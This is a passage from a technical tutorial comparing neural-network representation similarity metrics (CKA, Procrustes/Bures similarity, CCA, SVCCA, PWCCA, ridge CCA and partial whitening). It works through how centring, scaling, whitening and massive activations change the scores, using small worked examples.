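A shares 90% of its variance with B and 10% with C, which exactly matches the scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The score equals the shared fraction of variance whenever the two networks have equal total variance and each shared component has the same variance in both. If a shared component has variance λ in one network and μ in the other, it adds √(λμ) to the numerator of Procrustes similarity and λμ to that of CKA. Differences in strength therefore lower Procrustes similarity too, and like CKA it gives A and D a lower score than A and B, though only slightly.

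When each representation has only one unit, Procrustes similarity is the absolute value of the correlation between the two units, while CKA is the square of that correlation. This squaring alone could account for much of the difference between published CKA and Procrustes values, so comparing their sizes directly is risky.

The names can also be confusing. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) report the squared distance 2 − 2s, which runs from 0 to 2, and call it the orthogonal Procrustes distance. On this scale, A and B are 0.2 apart, and A and C are 1.8 apart. The *ReSi* benchmark lists this measure separately from an angular version, the arccosine of s, and from a "size-and-shape" distance, which does not divide by the norms and so depends on the scale of the activations.

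### The same score from the Gram matrices

Finding a rotation seems a very different exercise from comparing two tables of similarities between inputs, which is how CKA works. But Procrustes similarity has a second definition that uses only the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Tang and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in 2020 under the name normalized Bures similarity:

NBS = tr[(K^½LK^½)^½] / √(tr K × tr L).

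Harvey and colleagues proved that the two are identical. The matrix K^½LK^½ is the product of L^½K^½ with its own transpose, so its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of L^½K^½. The trace of its matrix square root is therefore the sum of those singular values. The nonzero ones are the same as the nonzero singular values of XᵀY, so the numerator is ‖XᵀY‖₊. The denominators also match, because tr K = ‖X‖² and tr L = ‖Y‖².

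Quantum physicists call the numerator the fidelity and use it to measure how hard two quantum states are to tell apart. The corresponding Bures distance, which was already well studied, equals the unscaled Procrustes distance. Harvey and colleagues note that similar results had appeared in mathematical work on other problems. Because the two distances are equal, an analyst can use whichever definition is more convenient. The rotation in the Procrustes definition shows which directions correspond, while the Gram matrices in the Bures definition make it clear that representations of different widths can be compared.

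Harvey and colleagues also derived limits on how far the score can be from CKA. If r is the number of components in each network, then

CKA / r ≤ s² ≤ r × CKA.

With one component on each side, both limits give s² = CKA, but they widen quickly as the number of components grows. For two networks with 101 components and a CKA of 0.5, the limits allow a Procrustes similarity anywhere from 0.07 to 1. In simulations with random matrices, the two scores could differ by a factor of two or three. These simulations don't measure the gap for trained networks, but they do show that the scores aren't interchangeable.

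### One large component against a hundred small ones

In the 101-component case, each of two networks has one component of variance 10 and a hundred of variance 1. The variances add up to 110, and their squares add up to 100 + 100 = 200. Any component the networks don't share is uncorrelated with everything in the other network.

| What the networks share | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
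| Only the large component | 100/200 = 0.50 | 10/110 = 0.09 |
| Only the hundred small components | 100/200 = 0.50 | 100/110 = 0.91 |

CKA can't distinguish the two cases, while Procrustes similarity puts them near opposite ends of its range. Procrustes similarity also varies, though less widely, across the five pairs of networks in the previous section that all had a CKA of 0.5. In the order of that table, the values are 0.71, 0.50, 0.50, 0.17 and 0.50.

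Whether Procrustes similarity is the better score depends on what the components encode, and we can't learn that from the variances alone. If the large component separates the classes that the networks have to recognise and the small ones are mostly noise, a Procrustes similarity of 0.09 is misleading, because the networks agree on the classes. A CKA of 0.5 is misleading if the small components carry a hundred finer distinctions and the networks agree on all of them.

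Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out how much a single component matters to each score. They start from an activation matrix X and make a copy in which random Gaussian noise replaces the inputs' positions along principal component k. The noise has the same variance as the component it replaces, and everything else stays as it was. They then assume that the noise is uncorrelated with all the original components, including the replaced one. Under that assumption, comparing X with its copy gives the singular values λᵢ for every untouched component and zero for component k. The variances haven't changed, so the divisors haven't either, and

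CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Procrustes similarity ≈ 1 − λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

The loss in CKA is proportional to the square of the component's variance, while the loss in Procrustes similarity is proportional to the variance. The formulas are approximate because random noise always has some chance correlation with the components, but this correlation shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Cloos and colleagues tested the formulas on electrode recordings from monkeys in five experiments. They replaced one component at a time, and the scores closely followed the predicted curves.

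The check confirms the algebra for an artificial kind of change. Two separately trained networks will usually differ in many components at once, with partial overlaps and unequal variances. CKA still has an exact formula in that case, the sum of λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² over pairs of components, but the nuclear norm has no equally simple one. What Harvey and colleagues offer is a lower limit, which they get by applying the CKA formula to the square roots of the Gram matrices:

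s ≥ [sum of √(λᵢμⱼ)(uᵢ·vⱼ)²] / √[(sum of λᵢ) × (sum of μⱼ)].

The weights in this sum are the square roots of the weights in CKA. Procrustes similarity equals the sum when each component of one network either coincides with a component of the other or is uncorrelated with all of them, as in the small networks above. When components partially overlap, Procrustes similarity can be higher.

A further step changes the weighting again. Many researchers report the angle whose cosine is the score, for reasons to do with distances that we come to below. Cloos and colleagues rescale this angle so that 1 again means a perfect match, dividing it by a right angle and subtracting the result from 1. The arccosine is very steep near 1, so small departures from a perfect match become much larger. In the 101-component example, replacing one component with noise has these effects:

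| Score | After losing the large component | After losing one small component | Ratio of the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.50 | 0.995 | 100 |
| Angular CKA | 0.33 | 0.94 | about 10 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.91 | 0.991 | 10 |
| Angular Procrustes | 0.73 | 0.91 | about 3 |

When CKA is close to 1, taking its arccosine reduces the dominance of the large component about as much as switching to the nuclear norm does. Far from 1, the arccosine is nearly linear and barely changes the weighting.

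Cloos and colleagues adjusted artificial data until two metrics reached chosen values. For one set of recordings, they found that a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. This can't hold in general, because whether one score guarantees the other depends on how the variance is spread over the components. Suppose two networks each have one component of variance 100 and ten thousand of variance 1, and they share all except the large one. Their Procrustes similarity is 10,000/10,100 = 0.99 and the angular version is 0.91, but their CKA is 0.5.

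### When a score becomes a distance

A single score is enough to compare two networks, but many methods for clustering a large set of networks or finding each one's nearest neighbours assume that dissimilarities behave like distances. A distance is zero only between equivalent objects, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B.

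The last condition, the triangle inequality, guarantees that if two networks are both close to a third, they can't be far from each other. Without it, a cluster built around one network may contain members that have little in common. Search algorithms also use the inequality to rule out distant candidates without measuring every distance.

The obvious way to turn a similarity into a dissimilarity is to subtract it from 1, and this fails even for our three small networks:

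| Dissimilarity | A to B | B to C | A to C through B | A to C directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − Procrustes similarity | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| Arccosine of Procrustes similarity | 0.451 | 1.266 | 1.717 | 1.471 |
| 1 − linear CKA | 0.012 | 0.890 | 0.902 | 0.988 |
| Arccosine of linear CKA | 0.156 | 1.461 | 1.617 | 1.559 |

In the first and third rows, the two-step distance is shorter than the direct distance, which violates the triangle inequality. Taking the arccosine, here in radians, fixes this for both metrics, and Williams and colleagues prove that it always does.

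The arccosine of CKA is a true distance. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two Gram matrices, treated as vectors. If we scale these vectors to length 1, they are points on a sphere, and the angle between two of them is the length of the shortest path along the surface. A detour through a third point can't be shorter, so the angles satisfy the triangle inequality. This argument doesn't depend on the kernel, so the arccosine of RBF CKA is also a true distance.

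Procrustes similarity needs one more step because each pair of networks has its own best rotation. We first rotate C to fit B as well as possible, then rotate B and C together so that B fits A as well as possible. Rotating B and C together doesn't change the angle between them, so the angle from A to C is now at most the angle from A to B plus the angle from B to C. A different rotation of C might fit A better, but that would only make the angle smaller.

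The argument uses only two facts about rotations: they preserve distances, and combining or undoing them gives another rotation. Williams and colleagues therefore define a family of generalized shape metrics, named after statistical shape analysis, where a shape is what remains of a set of points when we ignore its position, size and orientation. To define a metric, an analyst chooses a preprocessing step and a set of permitted transformations with the same two properties. The metric is the distance that remains between the two networks after the best permitted transformation. Permitting only reorderings of the units gives a strict metric that matches units one to one. Arbitrary linear maps don't qualify because they can change distances, but whitening both networks and then rotating them gives a true distance based on CCA. Partial whitening gives distances between that one and the distance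 from rotation alone.

Like the arccosine, the square root of 2 − 2s satisfies the triangle inequality, because it is the ordinary Procrustes distance after scaling both matrices to norm 1. Replacing s with CKA in this formula gives the Euclidean distance between the scaled Gram matrices. Ding and colleagues use the squared distance 2 − 2s, which is twice the entry in the first row of the table and so fails the triangle inequality in the same way. They acknowledge that their "distances" need not satisfy it. Williams and colleagues found violations in real data for the version of RSA that uses Spearman's rank correlation. Linear regression fails the more basic requirement of symmetry, because predicting X from Y gives a different score from predicting Y from X.

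How often 1 minus Procrustes similarity violates the triangle inequality depends on the data. Williams and colleagues compared 48 regions of the mouse brain by their responses to a film clip and found that 17 of the 1,128 pairs violated it at least once. When they compared the first layers of image classifiers from NAS-Bench-101, a large collection of network designs, 10,128 of 100,000 random pairs did, or about 10%. They had expected violations to be more common in large collections of similar networks, because the arccosine differs most from a straight line when similarity is high.

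Switching to the arccosine also changed the clusters. For the brain regions, the two versions gave cluster trees that were about 85% similar on an index of agreement between trees. The comparison doesn't show which tree is closer to the truth. The arccosine never changes the order of the scores, so each network keeps the same nearest neighbour. The differences come from clustering methods that add or average distances, such as Ward's method, which Williams and colleagues used.

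True distances also make it reasonable to look for coordinates for each network, which ordinary regression can then use. Williams and colleagues found that about 20 dimensions gave a good approximation. With enough dimensions, 95% of the distances between brain regions were off by at most about 5%, and 95% of those between networks by at most about 10%. Two dimensions distorted the distances badly, which is a reason to be careful with two-dimensional maps of networks.

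### What each score costs to compute

Both scores require the matrix XᵀY, which takes about nd² multiplications for n inputs and two layers of width d. CKA then squares and adds the entries. Its divisor also requires XᵀX and YᵀY, which take about nd² multiplications each, although in a large collection we compute these only once per network. The divisor for Procrustes similarity takes less computation, since ‖X‖ and ‖Y‖ take only about nd multiplications each, but the score also requires the singular values of XᵀY, and finding them takes a multiple of d³ operations.

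For 10,000 inputs and 512 units, nd² is 2.6 billion and d³ is 0.13 billion, so the decomposition adds fairly little computation. For 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, d³ is about four times as large as nd², so the decomposition takes up most of the computation. Switching to the n-by-n Gram matrices then makes sense, because the decomposition scales with n³ instead.

The hardest case is convolutional layers, which image networks use to compute the same set of features, called channels, at every position of a grid. Flattening an 8-by-8 grid with 64 channels gives each input a row of 4,096 numbers. Williams and colleagues instead give every position of every image its own row, with one column per channel. This makes 64 times as many rows but leaves only 64 columns, so forming XᵀY takes 64 times fewer multiplications and the decomposition about 260,000 times fewer. It also changes the metric. Flattening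 lets the rotation mix positions, so a network gets a perfect score with a copy of itself even if we scramble the copy's grid in the same way for every image. With one row per position, the rotation can only mix channels, so scrambling the grid lowers the score.

Even with this saving, large surveys take a lot of computation. Williams and colleagues compared every pair among 2,000 NAS-Bench-101 networks, almost two million pairs for each layer. Including pilot runs and some experiments they left out of the paper, the computation would have taken one processor core 260 years.

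## How centring, scaling and whitening change what is shared

So far we have centred every activation matrix and kept the relative variances the network produced. An analyst can instead leave the activations uncentred, or give every unit or every direction the same variance. Any of these changes can turn a high similarity score into a low one.

### Centring

Let u0 = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, a pattern with the same value for every input. Suppose network X has the units 3u1 and 10u0, and network W has 3u3 and 10u0. Each network has one unit that varies across inputs and one whose activation is always 5. The two varying units are uncorrelated, so the networks share only the constant unit.

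Without centring, the only nonzero entry of XᵀW is 100, and both XᵀX and WᵀW have 9 and 100 on the diagonal. The formula for linear CKA then gives

10,000 / (81 + 10,000) = 0.992.

Centring turns the constant units into columns of zeros. XᵀW becomes zero, and so does the score.

Centring can also raise a score. If a third network has one unit, 3u1, and another that is always zero, its uncentred score with X is 81/(√10,081 × 9) = 0.09. After centring, the two networks are identical and score 1.

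In general, if m and w are the vectors of mean activations, the uncentred XᵀW equals the centred one plus n·mwᵀ. The means therefore act like one more matched direction, often a strong one. Many layers end in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so their activations are never negative and their means are rarely negligible.

In Klabunde and colleagues' hierarchy of invariances, centring provides invariance to translation, which adds the same vector to the activations for every input. Gröger and colleagues call their centred matrices "row-centered", but they subtract the mean of each column, as we do. Subtracting the mean of each row, which is the average over units for a single input, doesn't remove a constant unit.

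### Scaling each unit, or the whole matrix

Standardisation divides each centred unit by its standard deviation, so the cross-covariance matrix becomes a matrix of correlations. In our small networks, A (3u1 and u2), B (3u1 and u3) and C (3u3 and u2), standardisation removes the factor of 3. Each network then has two equally strong patterns and shares one with each of the others, so every pair has a linear CKA of 0.5.

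This worked because each unit contained exactly one pattern. Suppose we rotate A so that its units are (3u1 + u2)/√2 and (3u1 − u2)/√2. The inputs keep the same arrangement, so the CKA between A and its rotated copy is 1. But the two new units have equal variance, so standardising multiplies both by the same factor and u1 keeps nine times the variance of u2. After standardising, the rotated A has a CKA of 9/(√82 × √2) = 0.70 with the standardised B and 0.08 with the standardised C. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) identifies both causes: standardisation does not remove correlations between units, and its result depends on the choice of coordinates.

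Duplicated units cause a similar problem. If A had nine copies of u2, standardising would give each copy the same variance as u1, and A would score 0.08 with B and 0.70 with C. Standardising also magnifies units that barely vary, and it is undefined for units that don't vary at all.

We can't fix this by making standardised scores invariant to rotation as well. As Kornblith and colleagues point out, the singular value decomposition splits any invertible linear map into a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis and another rotation. A score that is invariant to rotation and to the scale of each unit is therefore invariant to every invertible linear map.

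There can be good reasons to give up invariance to rotations instead. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the next layer can undo the change by dividing by that number. It generally can't undo a rotation this way, because rotating the inputs to a ReLU layer isn't usually equivalent to rotating its outputs. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes a variant of CKA for this case. It first centres each channel of an image network and divides it by its norm. For each pair of images, it then takes one dot product per channel and keeps only the largest. Reordering the channels or rescaling one of them doesn't change the result, but a rotation generally does.

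Dividing the whole matrix by its Frobenius norm is less disruptive. Ding and colleagues describe doing this after centring as standard practice. It has no effect on linear CKA or Procrustes similarity, which already divide out the overall scale, but it changes the Procrustes distance. The squared distance between A and a copy of A with doubled activations is 10 before rescaling and 0 after.

The distance depends on whether we centre the matrices before or after dividing them by their norms. If we divide X and W from the centring example by their uncentred norms, both √109, and then centre them, both matrices end up very small. Their squared distance is then 18/109 ≈ 0.17, which looks like a close match on a scale from 0 to 2. We should centre them first and then divide by the centred norms, which gives a squared distance of 2.

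### Units with very large activations

In language models, each row of the activation matrix usually belongs to one token (a word or part of a word), and a few units can have activations far larger than the rest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maximum absolute activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30–40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such large values in their middle layers, one or two principal components explained 50–90% of the variance in those layers, while in models whose activations grew gradually it took hundreds of components to explain that much.

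*LastOPD* (2026) reports the average absolute activation of every unit in five language models. The largest average was 32 to 83 times the median, depending on the model. Two models of the same lineage had 93% of their top units in common, so related models can be alike in which units have the largest activations.

Researchers distinguish massive activations from outlier dimensions. Massive activations occur only on particular tokens. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds them in a few fixed units, on the first token of a text and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They appear in the outputs of early layers, persist through the middle layers and fade towards the final layers. Outlier dimensions, the subject of *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), are units in the last layer with extreme activations on most inputs.

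A single token can determine a CKA score. Suppose we run two networks on 1,000 tokens. Each has a hundred uncorrelated units with variance 1, and none of them correlates with anything in the other network. Each also has one unit that is 300 on the first token and zero on all the others. This unit's variance is 300²/1,000 = 90, so

CKA = 90² / (90² + 100) = 0.988,

while Procrustes similarity is 90/190 = 0.47. Centring hardly helps, because the mean of the large unit is only 0.3. If we leave out the first token, both scores fall to zero.

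This happened with a simpler measure during debugging for *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers averaged activations over the tokens of each text and compared the averages by cosine similarity. Nearly every pair of words, including random pairs, scored about 1.000 because one early token dominated the averages. They excluded the first position from then on.

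Unexplained variance also adds up squares, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs activations from a small number of features. One trained on GPT-2 left only 0.4% of the total variance unexplained, but 13.7% of the variance on content tokens.

There are several remedies, and they remove different things:

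- For one version of its CKA map, *LastOPD* leaves out the top 1% of units in each model.
- *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares a model's activations on clean and altered text after removing the five units with the highest variance on the clean text. The same five can go from both matrices because both come from one model.
- *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) limits activations to the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles.
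- One of the methods in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* drops whole tokens, namely those whose centred activation vector is more than ten times as long as the median.

In our example, removing the unit or the token lowers CKA to 0, and standardising every unit lowers it to 1/101, or about 0.01. Dividing each row by its length would also lower CKA, because it stops any one token from dominating. It wouldn't help much against a unit that is large and variable on most tokens, since that unit would still dominate most rows.

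Removing large units can hide a real similarity between models. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* links outlier dimensions in the last layer to a tendency to predict frequent words, which the other units can counteract when a rarer word fits the context. Two models that share such a unit are similar in that respect, though perhaps not enough to justify a score of 0.99. *LastOPD* shows its results with and without the large units, so readers can see how much the results depend on them.

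### Whitening and canonical correlations

Whitening goes further than standardisation. It gives every direction in activation space variance 1, which also removes all correlations between units. Write S_XX = XᵀX/(n − 1) and S_YY = YᵀY/(n − 1) for the covariance matrices within each network, and S_XY for the cross-covariance matrix. Assume for now that S_XX and S_YY are invertible. The whitened activations are

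X̃ = X S_XX^(−½) and Ỹ = Y S_YY^(−½).

The covariance matrix of X̃ is S_XX^(−½) S_XX S_XX^(−½), which is the identity, and the same holds for Ỹ. The cross-covariance matrix of the whitened networks is therefore

T = S_XX^(−½) S_XY S_YY^(−½).

(Gröger and colleagues print S_YY^(−½) as the first factor too. This is a misprint, and with unequal widths the matrices couldn't even be multiplied.)

The first singular value of T is the largest covariance between X̃a and Ỹb over weight vectors a and b of length 1. Because X̃ is white, X̃a has variance aᵀa = 1, and likewise for Ỹb, so this covariance is also a correlation. X̃a is a weighted sum of the original units, Xw, with w = S_XX^(−½)a. As a runs over all vectors of length 1, w runs over all weights for which Xw has variance 1. Since scaling does not affect a correlation, the first singular value is the largest correlation between any weighted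 sum of units in the first network and any in the second.

For later singular values, each new a must be at right angles to the earlier ones. In terms of the original weights, this means wⱼᵀS_XXwₖ = 0, so the weighted sums Xwⱼ and Xwₖ are uncorrelated. These conditions define canonical correlation analysis (CCA). The singular values of T are the canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, and the sums Xw are the canonical variables.

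*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes that S_XX^(−½) is one of infinitely many matrices that whiten X, because rotating white data leaves it white. The choice doesn't matter for CCA, since rotations don't change singular values. Kornblith and colleagues use a matrix Q_X whose columns are orthonormal and span the same space as the columns of X. With Q_Y defined the same way for Y, the canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y.

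This also shows why CCA is invariant to invertible linear maps. If A is invertible, X and XA have the same column space, so their orthonormal bases differ only by a rotation. For the same reason, any rotation-invariant score becomes invariant to all invertible linear maps when it is applied to whitened data.

CCA gives a list of correlations, and there are two common ways to reduce it to one number. If d is the smaller width and p the larger, they are

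mean correlation = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_d)/d

mean squared correlation = (ρ₁² + … + ρ_d²)/d.

Several statistics packages call the sum of squared correlations Pillai's trace. Whitening makes all variances within a network equal, so linear CKA becomes (ρ₁² + … + ρ_d²)/√(dp) and Procrustes similarity becomes (ρ₁ + … + ρ_d)/√(dp). Multiplying these by √(p/d) gives the two CCA summaries, the mean squared correlation and the mean correlation respectively. If the widths are equal, this factor is 1, so each metric on whitened data equals its CCA summary.

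The factor can matter a lot when the widths are unequal. If a two-dimensional network shares both its directions with an eight-dimensional one, both CCA summaries are 1, because they divide by the smaller width. Linear CKA on the same whitened data is 2/√(2 × 8) = 0.5.

In our example, A and B have canonical correlations 1 and 0, and so do A and C. Both pairs score 0.5 on either summary, compared with 0.988 and 0.012 for linear CKA on the raw activations. The two networks with one component of variance 10 and a hundred of variance 1 make the pattern clearer:

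| What the networks share | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the large component | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Only the hundred small components | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Unlike the other two scores, CCA gives every component the same weight whatever its variance, so it simply counts directions.

Whitening changes the data more when the variances of different directions are more unequal. In an experiment with small images of handwritten digits, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* reports variances from about 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and almost exactly 1 afterwards. Whitening therefore increased the variance of the weakest direction by a factor of about 2,400 relative to the strongest, and if the weakest direction contains mostly noise, that noise was amplified by the same factor.

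### Compromises between raw and whitened activations

Several methods are designed to keep some of CCA's flexibility without giving the weakest directions full weight. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) drops those directions before whitening. It keeps enough of each network's largest principal components to account for a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%, then averages the canonical correlations between the two reduced representations.

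SVCCA's score can depend sharply on the threshold. At 99%, SVCCA keeps both components of A, B and C, and every pair scores 0.5. At 80%, it keeps only the strong component of each, so A and B score 1 and A and C score 0. SVCCA is invariant to a linear map only if the map doesn't change which subspace SVCCA keeps. In the 101-component example, the 99% threshold removes just one of the hundred small components, so SVCCA still behaves much like CCA.

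Projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, keeps all the canonical correlations but replaces their simple average with a weighted one. In the definition that Kornblith and colleagues give, the weight of canonical variable hᵢ is

αᵢ = |hᵢ·x₁| + |hᵢ·x₂| + …,

where the xⱼ are the units of the first network and hᵢ has length 1. A canonical variable therefore counts for more if it contributes strongly to many units. In A, the weights are 3 for u1 and 1 for u2, so PWCCA is 3/4 = 0.75 for A and B and 0.25 for A and C.

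PWCCA is asymmetric because its weights come only from the first network. B and C share u3, which is weak in B and strong in C. They score 0.25 with weights from B but 0.75 with weights from C. If we square both the dot products and the correlations, the weighted average equals the fraction of the first network's variance that linear regression can predict from the second.

Gröger and colleagues define each weight differently, as the sum of a canonical variable's absolute values over the inputs, and attribute this definition to the method's reference implementation. If we scale the canonical variables to equal variance, as CCA usually does, these weights no longer depend on how strongly each variable features in the activations. In our example, both weights would be 2, and A would score 0.5 with B and with C. PWCCA scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable if the papers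 used different weights.

Ridge CCA changes the whitening step itself. It adds a constant κ to every variance before dividing, so very weak directions no longer get magnified to full strength. With λᵢ, μⱼ and the overlaps (uᵢ·vⱼ)² defined as in the formula for linear CKA, each λᵢ becomes λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) and each μⱼ becomes μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ). Applying linear CKA to the result gives

[sum of λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / ((λᵢ + κ)(μⱼ + κ))] / [√(sum of (λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ))²) × √(sum of (μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ))²)].

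When κ is 0, the score is linear CKA on whitened data, which equals the mean squared canonical correlation if both representations have the same width. As κ grows, the score approaches ordinary linear CKA.

Williams and colleagues offer another route, partial whitening. For a centred matrix X and a number α between 0 and 1, they compute

X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−½))

and then find the best rotation. At α = 1 this leaves the centred activations unchanged, and at α = 0 it whitens them fully. For A, XᵀX has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so the amplitude of u1 becomes 3α + (1 − α) = 1 + 2α, while the amplitude of u2 stays at 1. The same happens to the strong and weak patterns of B. The Procrustes similarity of A and B is then

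(1 + 2α)² / ((1 + 2α)² + 1).

The two methods give these scores:

| Method | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge CCA, κ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ridge CCA, κ = 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Ridge CCA, κ = 9 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Linear CKA (κ → ∞) | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| Partial whitening, α = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Partial whitening, α = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Partial whitening, α = 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Williams and colleagues describe partial whitening as a kind of ridge CCA, but the two methods treat very weak directions differently. As an amplitude s goes to zero, ridge CCA turns it into s/√(s² + κ), which also goes to zero, while partial whitening turns it into αs + 1 − α, which approaches 1 − α. Ridge CCA therefore protects better against whitening magnifying noise.

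Both methods also depend on the overall scale of the activations, unless we choose κ relative to that scale or first divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm. Multiplying all activations by ten raises the score for A and B from 0.80 to 0.89 with α = 0.5, but lowers it from 0.96 to 0.54 with κ = 9. Repeating every input a hundred times has the same effect, because it also multiplies XᵀX by 100. Williams and colleagues call XᵀX the covariance matrix, but their formula omits the factor 1/(n − 1). Including it would change the score at α = 0.5 from 0.80 to 0.75, and dividing by the Frobenius norm first would make it 0.69. The scores at the endpoints of α don't change, but an intermediate value of α means little unless the exact scaling and normalisation are also stated.

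A test in *Geometric Stability* (2026) suggests how much of the original inequality can remain after this kind of regularised whitening. The researchers removed the top 30 principal components from a representation and compared the result with the original, using a version of CKA that corrects for chance similarity. The score was −0.076 on centred data and −0.054 on whitened data. Full whitening should have kept the score close to 1. With 768 directions, for example, removing 30 lowers linear CKA only to √(738/768) = 0.98. But the researchers used a shrinkage parameter of 0.1, which pulls the estimated variances towards one another before whitening. A plausible explanation is that this left the weak directions weak. Whitening did lower the starting value of the paper's own stability score, which is based on cosine distances, from 0.98 to 0.50. The researchers consider this drop consistent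 with amplified noise.

Kornblith and colleagues decided against ridge CCA for exploratory work. One can choose κ by testing how well a mapping between the networks predicts new data, but this takes a lot of computation, and the resulting score is biased by the sample size. They also argue that a better mapping isn't the goal, and that tuning κ makes it less clear what "similarity" means.

### When a layer is as wide as the number of inputs

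Full whitening has a limitation that no choice of summary can overcome, which is the reason for the practical objection we met at the start. A score that ignores invertible linear maps can't distinguish between full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove this as follows.

Let X and Y be n-by-p matrices of rank n, which requires p ≥ n, and let Z be any third representation. The n rows of X are linearly independent, so we can add p − n further rows to make an invertible p-by-p matrix X′. We do the same with Y to get Y′, and define A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and X′A = Y′. Looking only at the first n rows gives XA = Y. If the score s ignores invertible linear maps, then

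s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

So X and Y get the same score with every other representation, whatever their activations are.

The proof assumes rank n, but the columns of a centred matrix sum to zero, so its rank is at most n − 1. The argument still works if we apply it to the first n − 1 rows, which are independent if the rank is n − 1. This gives an A that maps these rows of X to those of Y. In both matrices, the last row is minus the sum of the others, so A maps it correctly too. A width of n − 1 is therefore enough for centred data.

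Our small networks are one unit short of this limit, which is three units for four inputs. If we add a very faint third unit to each network (0.001u3 to A, 0.001u2 to B and 0.001u1 to C), all canonical correlations between any two of them become 1, so the networks are identical under CCA. The linear CKA of A and C is still 0.012.

CCA gradually loses its ability to distinguish networks as the number of dimensions in their layers approaches the limit of n − 1. Two subspaces with d and p dimensions inside a space of n − 1 dimensions must share at least d + p − (n − 1) dimensions, and each shared dimension gives a canonical correlation of 1. Two full-rank layers of 512 units, compared on 1,000 inputs, will therefore have at least 25 perfect correlations even if the networks are unrelated. For A, B and C in their original form, the minimum is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 shared dimension, so the score of 0.5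 that every pair received is the lowest CCA can give them.

More inputs help, but wide layers may need a great many. Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has examples, and they find it unnatural for a similarity score to need more examples than training did. Williams and colleagues found that, for image networks, estimates based on full linear invariance needed more inputs to settle than those based on partial whitening or rotations alone. Below the limit, the remaining correlations still have a chance level well above zero, which we discuss with the simulations.

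SVCCA can avoid the theorem by reducing the width first, and ridge CCA avoids it by giving up invariance to linear maps. Both use variance to decide which directions get less weight, so neither method is neutral.

### Should a metric ignore linear maps?

The main argument for whitening is that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map. On this view, the variance along a direction is an arbitrary feature of how the network stores information, and whitening puts representations in a standard form so that we can compare what they store. Whitening is also the natural choice for measuring what a linear readout could extract.

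The argument covers what the next layer can compute from its input, but not which activations the current layer can produce. Multiplying ReLU outputs by an arbitrary matrix can make some of them negative, and a ReLU layer can't produce negative values. The standard form also depends on the inputs, because whitening uses their covariance matrix. A direction with little variance on photographs of animals may have a lot on photographs of buildings, so a transform that whitens one set generally doesn't whiten the other.

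Kornblith and colleagues reply that variance affects how fast networks learn. If training stops early or the network has more weights than it needs, the final solution also depends on the scale of its inputs. They also cite the popularity of batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, as a sign that scale matters. Rotating the activations, by contrast, does not change the distribution of training outcomes if the initial weights have no preferred direction.

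They also argue that distances between activations are meaningful, and these distances depend mainly on the large principal components. Their evidence is that such distances work well in practice, for instance in style transfer, where a program redraws one image in the style of another.

This supports keeping variance in the comparison, but it doesn't show that a component's variance measures its importance. Massive activations are a counterexample, since a full stop or the first token of a text can account for much of a layer's variance while carrying little meaning. Low-variance directions aren't necessarily noise, either. A trained network usually gives the same activations for the same input, so activity along these directions may be fully reproducible, and a later layer may rely on it.

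Transformers provide a more direct test of whether scale contains information. Kornblith and colleagues compared ten translation models at several points inside each layer, including just before and just after a step that multiplies every unit by its own learned factor. CCA is unaffected by this kind of scaling, so its scores were identical before and after the step, but linear CKA's scores changed. After the step, linear CKA showed a regular alternation between two types of sublayer, which was consistent across the ten models and did not appear in the CCA scores. Its accuracy at matching corresponding sublayers also rose from 78.6% to 95.6%. At least in these models, the learned scales were a reproducible part of the representation.

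## What a score says about linear readouts

The dispute over whitening is about how much weight low-variance directions should get, and linear readouts make that question concrete. A linear readout, also called a decoder or linear probe, is a weighted sum of a layer's units that approximates some target, such as whether each photograph shows an animal. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) showed in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that linear CKA and the mean squared canonical correlation both measure how closely the best readouts of two networks agree, averaged over random targets. The two scores differ in which property of the readout they penalize.

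### Two readouts of one target

Let z be a list of n target values, one for each input. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

‖z − Xw‖² + c‖w‖².

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = (XᵀX + cI)⁻¹Xᵀz, so the readout predicts

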